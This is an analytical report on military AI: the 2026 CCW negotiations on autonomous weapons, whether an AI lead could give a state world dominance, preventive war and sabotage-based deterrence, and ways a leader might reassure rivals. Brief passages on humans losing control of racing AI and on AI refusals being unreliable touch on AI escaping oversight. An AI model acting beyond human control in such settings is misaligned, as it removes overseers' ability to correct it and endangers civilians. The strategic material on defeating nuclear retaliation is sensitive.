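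The chair also recorded how the group understood "specific group of targets". If planners pick out a particular formation, they have determined the group of targets themselves. If they only name a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects in that class to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. This helps with the earlier example of the brigade that launches drones at a tank formation, but it doesn't settle whether the drones count as autonomous once the tanks scatter.

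Several states regretted what the group had removed. Brazil's delegate listed references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had appeared in every previous version, and also regretted the absence of a clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba's delegate regretted losing ethics and explainability as well. In den Bosch could still point to a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

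Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes. Two diplomatic sources told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Reuters reported that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment in particular. A week later, the American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and judgment.

States can praise the same paragraphs because they interpret them differently. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the form and method. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use and creates no new legal standard. The American policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly loose. When a government says it supports human control, an assessor should ask what its soldiers have to do before a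 weapon fires.

### What each side wanted in November

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reported that the previous one had also ended without binding controls. The proposals below come from Bot Mutiny, the September transcript, and *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

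| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within one year |
| The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni | A two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol |
| Britain, France, Germany | Negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding |
| India | More time for structured discussion, with states comparing their national practice |
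| United States | Five more years of talks, towards a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | More discussion in the expert group, and no new restrictions |

Sources disagree about the European position. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules, while The Insider says they favour a document without the force of a treaty, as do Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye. The transcript is better evidence of France's position. In September the French delegate said that the next mandate could be one for negotiations, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. This fits the middle position in the table.

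The United States made its case in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards quotes. It argued that states could adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. Washington also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The ICRC replies to claims of this kind that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically advanced wars. That is true, but the same wars might have been even worse with less accurate weapons, and neither side has offered a comparison that isolates the effect of autonomy.

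Singapore's delegate objected to a quick treaty, saying it would hardly be effective if the states that build these weapons stayed outside it. Earlier in the meeting, New Zealand's delegate had said that the work had identified the key issues and that negotiators could settle the rest.

### How the conference ended

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK. The dispute was partly about the European Union, an observer that Russia accused of making politically motivated statements. Procedural quarrels also prevented states from formally reviewing the convention.

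The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. States gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale*, citing the French agency AFP, reports that the word "negotiation" was dropped because some delegations objected to it. In 2028 the experts are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted this.

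Blame for the weak result depends on whether one judges countries by their goals or their conduct. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo extract that singles out the United States as an opponent of a negotiating mandate. According to Antena 3, the Guardian reported that Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and acted in bad faith, whereas the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed both countries for blocking stronger language.

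These reports are compatible. Russia did the most to delay the conference, but the United States would probably not have accepted a binding mandate regardless of what Russia did. According to the Guardian, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. Supporting a protocol carries little risk for a government when others are certain to block it. In 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI.

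Counts of the states in favour of a treaty vary because they measure different things. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the CCW. It put general support for a binding instrument at 130 states, and more than 95 spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Under the CCW's rules, a single member can block a decision, however large the majority.

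Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result a significant achievement, and she stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It had cited blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before their use became widespread. That precedent suggests states can act early, but they have less motive to do so now, because armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers and now depend on drones.

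States that want a treaty could still negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, so such a treaty can influence a country that hasn't joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons is less likely to restrain a power that believes these weapons will decide the next war. For estimates up to the end of 2028, the safest assumption is that no binding treaty on autonomous weapons will limit the leading military powers. Even a strict CCW protocol would do little against a ruler who uses robots on demonstrators, because the convention applies to armed conflict and not to riots.

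## Whether a lead in AI could be turned into world dominance

No binding treaty stops a state that pulls ahead in AI from looking for weapons that would let it rule the others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that a state or group has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, quotes this definition. The definition describes an ability, so a state could have the advantage and never use it. It also sets a very high bar, since a state that could defeat China would still fall short if Russia could destroy its cities.

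Later writers argued that a small lead might be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) examined how rapid progress in AI could turn a slight lead into a decisive one, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI.

In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre warned a US Senate committee about "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". He thought it might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical AI that outperforms human abilities. His example, which The Washington Times (2025) quoted, was an AI so good at breaking through cyber defences that its first strike would completely disable a retaliatory cyber strike. This is much less than world dominance, because a country that can no longer hack back still has its missiles.

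### From a lead to dominance

A claim that the leader in AI will dominate the world combines several claims, and an assessor can test them separately.

| What has to happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| One state gets well ahead in AI | Several states advance at about the same speed |
| It stays ahead for long enough | Rivals copy, steal or buy what it has |
| Its AI produces much better weapons | Experiments are slow, or physics sets limits |
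| It builds the weapons in quantity | Factories, chips and energy run short |
| The weapons defeat nuclear retaliation | Rivals hide some of their forces |
| Its leaders choose to attack or threaten | They fear failure, or object to the killing |

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so if the state leading in AI is one of them, it would have to disarm, deter or win over the other eight.

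### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Missiles in silos are easy to locate, so several states also keep some on submarines or trucks.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the world has a century's worth of new sensing technology. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service life. They assume the tenfold speed and avoid predicting dates.

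The paper describes a way AI could help detect submarines. A submarine's metal hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances. These sensors are hard to use at sea because they need extreme cooling. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, with some promise but no confirmed breakthrough.

Better magnetic sensors might extend detection range less than one would expect, because a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive can detect the same submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. Detecting it ten times as far away would take a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity, and natural magnetic noise would make that harder. Covering an ocean would probably require huge numbers of sensors, which someone would have to build, place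 and maintain without interference from the submarine's owner.

The attacker would then have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. One surviving American Ohio-class submarine could launch up to 20 missiles, each with several warheads. But the attempts may not be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same type, which would help the attacker, but a hidden flaw in the sensor could let them all survive.

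Missiles on trucks are easier to see but harder to track. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. The truck could then be anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. The attacker would have to keep watching the truck and correct the missile's course in flight. AI could help by searching satellite radar images much faster than human analysts can.

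AI could also help the truck hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report led by Burdette (2026), examines the contest between hiding and finding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time movements for moments when no satellite is overhead.

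The RAND team gives two reasons why the finder may still fail. The first is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This is a weak argument, because delivery companies find good enough solutions to NP-hard routing problems every day. The second reason is much stronger. Even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, such as the location of a truck that a satellite can't see because it is in a tunnel.

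### Missile defence and attacks on command

A leader that could not destroy every enemy missile might try to shoot down the rest. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys and decide which interceptor to fire at each. But nuclear weapons do so much damage that stopping most of them may not be enough. If 50 warheads are on their way and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, five will get through on average. The chance of stopping all 50 is about 0.5 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the defence would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

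A defence could still be dangerous in combination with a first strike. In an invented example, a rival has 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 98 per cent of them, leaving ten. The same defence would let one of the ten through on average, and would have about a 35 per cent chance of stopping them all. An assessor who dismisses the first strike and the missile defence separately, because neither would work alone, could miss the danger of using both.

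A rival can counter a continental missile defence by building more warheads and decoys, or by delivering some weapons by cruise missile or underwater drone, which interceptors in space would not stop. It may have time to do this, since such a defence is hard to build in secret.

A cyber attack would require less building, because the leader in AI would only have to stop launch orders from reaching missile crews, not destroy the missiles. But nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their commanders. Every new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Retired Russian officers have described a system called Perimeter that can pass on launch orders after the country's leaders are dead. A cyber attack that cut a government off from its nuclear forces might therefore trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

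It isn't clear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report, attackers now have the advantage because they need only one weakness in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. AI that wrote software with far fewer mistakes could reverse this. But AI tools that monitor a network for attacks also give intruders something new to compromise. The transition could be the most dangerous period, since military systems often run old software for decades. An attacker could immediately use an AI that finds weaknesses, while a defender might need years to replace the code.

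The attacker could not rehearse against the real system without risking discovery. It would have to trust that its attack would work completely the first time against several isolated networks whose details it only partly knew. A cautious government would not rely on Mitre's wonder weapon against nuclear forces unless it were far better than his own example.

### Whether numbers can beat quality

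Armies of cheap autonomous weapons are another possible source of dominance. The RAND report compares 300 superb autonomous fighter jets with 950 cheaper drones. According to ScienceBlog, the drones win every time.

The calculation uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote during the First World War. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College Press, explains that a force twice as large was once twice as powerful, but that machine guns and artillery made it four times as deadly. The larger force can fire twice as many shots, and its enemy has twice as many targets to destroy.

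If each jet is nine times as effective as each drone, the losses are:

Jets lost per hour = k × drones left

Drones lost per hour = 9k × jets left

Here k is the average number of jets that one drone destroys in an hour. A University of Oxford lecture on air combat shows what follows when one adds up these losses over a battle. Multiply each side's effectiveness by the square of its numbers, and the difference between the two results stays constant:

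9 × jets² − drones² = constant

At the start, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' strength is 950² = 902,500. The drones are stronger by 92,500, so about 304 drones (√92,500) are left when the last jet falls. The two sides would be equal if there were 900 drones. The jets would win if each were slightly more than ten times as effective as a drone, instead of nine times.

ScienceBlog says the jets kill nine enemies for every jet lost, which is a different assumption. If that ratio held throughout the battle, the jets would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 jets. Under the square law, the ratio of losses depends on how many aircraft each side has. At the start of this battle, about 2.8 drones would be lost for each jet lost. A claim that a weapon has a nine-to-one advantage is therefore unclear unless it specifies what the ratio measures.

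The square law also assumes that every aircraft can reach and fire at any enemy, that pilots or software switch to a new target as soon as one is destroyed, and that nobody retreats or runs out of ammunition. These assumptions rarely hold in real air battles. Most of the aircraft may never meet, and those in a crowd can get in each other's way. Records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War don't fit the square law, and massing aircraft did not bring the advantage it predicts.

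Drones that explode on impact fit the law even less well, because each can attack only once. Analysts often use the naval officer Wayne Hughes's salvo equations for this kind of attack. In a simple version, the number of ships lost is the number of weapons that get past the defence divided by the number of hits needed to sink a ship. If 100 drones attack, the defence stops 80 and five hits sink a ship, four ships are lost. With 160 drones, 60 per cent more, the losses quadruple to 16 ships. A defence that could stop all 160 would prevent any losses.

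The RAND team based its estimate of how much quality matters on fighter aircraft from 1945. Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so by the square law, Mustangs could match the jets if they outnumbered them three to one. The team suggests that a ninefold advantage is about the largest a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. That may hold for the past, but someone who expects a century of progress in a decade has no reason to accept it as a limit. A rival facing a hundredfold advantage would need ten times the numbers.

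Larger fleets also won 25 of 28 naval wars in research cited by the U.S. Naval Institute's *Bigger Fleets Win*. Smaller fleets with better technology won the other three. But larger fleets often belonged to richer states, which could also replace their losses.

Cheap robots would help a weaker state resist a leader that had only a small number of excellent weapons. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost as much as about 202 J-20s. However, a leader with automated factories could have better weapons and more of them. The same equation would then predict a very one-sided battle.

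The country that leads in AI today may not lead in production. Layton, a fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, describes the concern that in a long war American industry could not quickly replace the military's losses, so the country's technological lead would shrink. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out* argues that widespread sensors and large numbers of accurate missiles and drones are giving defenders the tactical advantage. This makes conquest harder, although it also exposes fixed bases. Even a robot army that could cross any border would have to defeat a nuclear rival's missiles before it could safely occupy the country.

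### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might also become dominant without attacking anyone. The forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether such a country could grow so fast that its economy dwarfs all others. The country would not have to break any international norms to do this. The post sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

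Sytsma calls a lead of this kind a decisive economic advantage. In this situation, the economy itself widens the leader's advantage until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour in every job. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware that runs it. Once the original head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens:

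Yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

Yearly change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

The number a is negative if the follower can copy the leader's technology. With a at −0.14, the quality gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If a is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI and the gap grows faster as it widens, which people often call an intelligence explosion. b measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI, and c measures how much better AI increases use. d is negative because followers adopt the technology too.

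The gaps can grow even when a and d are both negative, if b × c is greater than a × d. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are −0.2 while b and c are 0.9. There b × c is 0.81 and a × d is 0.04, so the leader pulls away without an intelligence explosion. In another, a and d are −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. There b × c is 0.005 and a × d is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

Hardware shortages can slow the leader down but can also protect its lead. If the leader spends its extra income on data centres and chips, it can use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more. The follower can't afford the same hardware and falls further behind.

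Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges, and with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He also varied how quickly investment could follow success. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
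| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gap eventually closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In the others, it grew but stayed below a hundredfold, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

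These percentages are shares of runs and should not be read as probabilities. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. But Sytsma drew the parameter that determines whether one occurs uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight of all runs had one by construction. The upper limit of that range rests on several assumptions, including that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely should give most weight to the runs without one, in which hundredfold gaps were far less common.

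A follower's ability to respond also depends on whether an intelligence explosion caused the lead. Sytsma tested a strong policy of denying the leader advanced chips and supplies once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. This prevented the hundredfold gap in about 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of cases with one. The model leaves out alliances and most political responses, so these figures are weak evidence of what a real coalition could do.

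Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can force others to obey. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Wealth would matter more if the leader used it to pay for submarine sensors and missile defences. If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's and it spent a tenth of that on AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. The follower might be able to hide a small nuclear force for a while, but it could not match the leader in an arms race.

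### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The closest historical case to a first mover with a wonder weapon is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It had the world's largest economy, a weapon that no defence could reliably stop and no nuclear retaliation to fear.

The atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, although historians disagree about how much. They may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but nobody can show that one would otherwise have happened. The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe. In 1946 Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost eleven months. The United States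 sent bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. It overcame the blockade by flying in food and coal.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs (9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948) and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. American leaders were also reluctant to start another war after sending most of their soldiers home.

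The American lead in building an atomic bomb was shorter than the US government expected. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union, whose program had been helped by spies inside the American project, tested one the next month.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs is a single case and can't establish a rule. It also differs from a lead in AI in an important way, because AI might help its owner make better AI, which atomic bombs could not do for the United States. But the monopoly shows that a country can be the only one with a weapon and still have too few, and that a government may decline to use even a large advantage. An assessor of an AI-powered weapon should therefore ask how many the leader could build before a rival had its own.

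### How long a lead would last

Pruet and colleagues observe that few countries produce the most advanced AI models, but many groups are not far behind. AI knowledge spreads when companies publish research, employees change jobs and spies steal secrets. Drones spread even faster because armies can capture them.

A state with the best AI may also be slow to put it into weapons, and a lead of a few months in models could disappear before officials finish writing the contract for the first weapon. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly argues that the American armed forces' problem with military AI is institutional rather than technological.

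The main reply is that a short lead may be enough if AI speeds up its own development. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that spying and leaking happen at human speed, so if a country made progress at 100 times the normal pace, its secrets would not reach others 100 times faster.

A lead of a few months matters more when the technology is improving faster. Suppose a rival is always four months behind. Sytsma cites an estimate that software progress recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. At that rate, the leader's software would be about 1.6 times as effective as the rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month for both sides, the same four-month lead would make the leader's software 16 times as effective.

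Small differences in ability can also have large effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap that looks attractive until several moves later. If only one side's AI can plan far enough ahead to detect such traps, that side can set them and the other cannot avoid them.

The reply is weaker if the rival steals the AI itself rather than the blueprint for one weapon, because a rival with enough computers to run the AI could immediately start designing weapons with it. The reply also assumes that research is mostly thinking. Microsoft aims to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues contrast this goal with a warning from the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down if good predictions from a wrong theory persuade researchers to keep using that theory.

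Even if research became very fast, factories would still take time to build. Sytsma gives figures of 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Robots might shorten those times, but someone would have to build the robots first. A lead of a few months therefore favours weapons that consist mostly of software, such as programs that attack a rival's command network. Covering the oceans with sensors or building a missile defence would probably need a lead of years, and rivals would see much of the work in progress.

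## How rivals may act against a feared leader

A state that sees a rival building submarine sensors and missile defences can start a preventive war, an attack made now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, before it knows whether the systems work. Such a war could kill millions even if the systems would have failed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but think other governments might fear such an advantage enough to risk nuclear war. Trying for world dominance may therefore be dangerous even if an assessor concludes that achieving it is nearly impossible.

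### The commitment problem

Two states may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war, even if each knows exactly what the other wants and can do. The political scientist Robert Powell explained why in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). When power is shifting quickly, the rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength. The declining state knows in advance that the rising state may have no reason to keep this promise once it is strong.

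In an invented example, a rival has 50 per cent of the power and expects to have 10 per cent once the leader's weapons are ready. A war now would stop the leader, but the rival would lose 30 percentage points and be left with 20 per cent. That is more than 10, so it fights. If it would lose 45 points in the war, it would be left with 5 per cent and would do better to accept its decline. The two choices are equal when it would lose 40 points in the war, the same as the loss it expects without one.

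A deal in which the leader promises the rival 25 per cent for ever could leave both sides better off, because the rival would get more than it would keep by fighting and the leader would avoid a war. But once the leader is able to take 90 per cent, it will have no reason to keep its promise and settle for 75.

The example treats both the decline and the success of the attack as certain. Let p be the probability that the leader will otherwise reduce the rival to 10 per cent, and s the probability that an attack would prevent this. With a war that costs 30 points, fighting pays only if:

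p × s × 40 > 30

Attacking is better for the rival than waiting only if p × s is above 0.75. If a rival were 90 per cent sure that it would decline (p = 0.9) and 80 per cent sure that an attack would prevent this (s = 0.8), p × s would be 0.72, so it would still do slightly better by waiting.

The formula still leaves out a great deal. It puts destroyed cities and lost influence on the same scale, although a nuclear war could harm a country more than any decline would. It also omits timing, which may favour war because the damage comes at once, while the decline could last for generations. It omits the rival's other options, such as copying the technology, finding allies or building more warheads. A ruler who expects to lose his position may accept odds that are terrible for his country. The leading country might also attack first if it expects an attack.

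*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. AI research looks harmless from outside. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

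Past attacks on nuclear programmes are weak evidence that a country would attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. A war over AI might instead begin with a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make such a crisis more dangerous.

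### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to use the fear of a leader to keep the peace, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes it as a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If every state expects this response, none should make such a bid. Rivals might begin by secretly interfering with the training of an AI system, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally fire missiles.

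The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, but a state with a second-strike capability can wait for an attack, while a saboteur has to act on suspicion, before the bid succeeds. Critics doubt that states could see a bid coming, agree on what counts as one, or stop it without starting a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is a 2025 reply to the proposal by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

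Nuclear inspectors could measure something physical. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that a serious bid would need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that spies and hackers could learn what was happening inside. This is a good answer for the buildings but a weaker one for the software, since a company could move its computers from customer service to weapons research without changing anything a satellite can photograph.

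Red lines are also hard to draw. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI companies release slightly better systems every few months and no single release is obviously a bid for dominance. The proposal is therefore to watch for projects in which AI systems do AI research largely by themselves and each generation builds the next. But this line is already blurred. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may have begun, because AI agents now write so much of the code that AI engineers use. States would have to agree on how much human work keeps a project within the line, and then find out how much a secret laboratory still uses.

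Sabotage could also escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to put data centres far from cities so that even a missile strike would kill few people. Setting out these steps helps only if the early ones work, because if cyberattacks merely delay the leader, a frightened rival has to choose between giving up and firing missiles at a nuclear power. There is some evidence that the milder steps are available. Patell and Guest suggest that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, may already be able to cut power to important military data centres. Stopping an AI programme for years would be much harder than causing a blackout.

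The proposal is more convincing as a prediction than as a plan for peace. Frightened states would probably try sabotage whether or not anyone had agreed on the rules. That possibility should lower an assessor's estimate of the chance that a first mover gains dominance and raise the estimate of the chance of war.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest examine the opposite approach, in which the United States would try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it easy to do so. In the invented example, a little reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the rival is certain that an attack would work and 90 per cent sure that the leader will become able to overpower it. If the rival is also certain that the leader would do so, p is 0.9 and the rival fights. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the leader would hold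 back, p falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the rival waits.

A promise alone gives little reassurance. Let V be what an aggressive leader would gain from dominance and m what the leader would lose by breaking the promise. The promise restrains the leader only if m is at least as large as V. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, especially if their country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the president.

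An expensive peaceful gesture doesn't solve this. A leader that spends m at the start ends up with V − m if it dominates and −m if it holds back. The difference is V, however much it spent. An aggressive state would pay for the gesture, avoid an attack and then dominate its rivals anyway.

A deposit works better because the leader loses it only by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take the chips back by force, though it would at least have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

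Other guarantees would limit the weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, so its owner can't use it to start a war. It needs a reliable way to detect an attack, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to fool the detector. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only needs to detect its location, which is easier. But the rival would still need proof that the leader had no missiles without this feature. AI systems that refused to help attack other countries would be another guarantee, but developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable.

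Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest show that such a law could easily fail to cover AI-powered weapons because of its wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A surprise attack by machines might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

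The strategy's main weakness is that most measures strong enough to reassure a rival would be unacceptable to the government making them. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today. Some gestures could also backfire, because special rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that the weapons were coming. Reassurance works best on rivals that are not very frightened, and they are the least likely to attack. It could still sway a rival close to the threshold for attacking, as in the example. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs a guarantee only for those ten years.

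In a 2025 article that Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja say that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Neither side can cite a real case, since no state has ever had such an advantage to give up.

### Whether to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race, because a comfortable lead would let it slow down later and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack before the United States had won and that Washington would actually use its lead for safety.

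Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose an AI race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether. A race would push armies to automate faster, leaving less time to think in a crisis. It might tempt a weaker nuclear power to let AI make launch decisions. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, both sides might also go to war expecting to win. The danger of losing control comes from haste. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

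The argument is weakest on the danger of losing the race. A country that refuses to race can be overtaken too, and probably more easily. This danger counts against racing only if American racing makes China race harder, so a lot depends on what China is doing now. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They find neither secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race nor public statements of such a goal. But a well-hidden Chinese programme would look much the same from outside.

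Rendall and colleagues note that politicians who think superintelligence is science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control. Convincing governments to take AI seriously could therefore reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of preventive war.

Their most practical proposal is for states to share AI safety research even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. No government wants its rival to lose control of a dangerous machine, so this kind of help needs little trust. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes AI follow orders reliably may also make it a better weapon.

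### What the US–China dialogue has produced

China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

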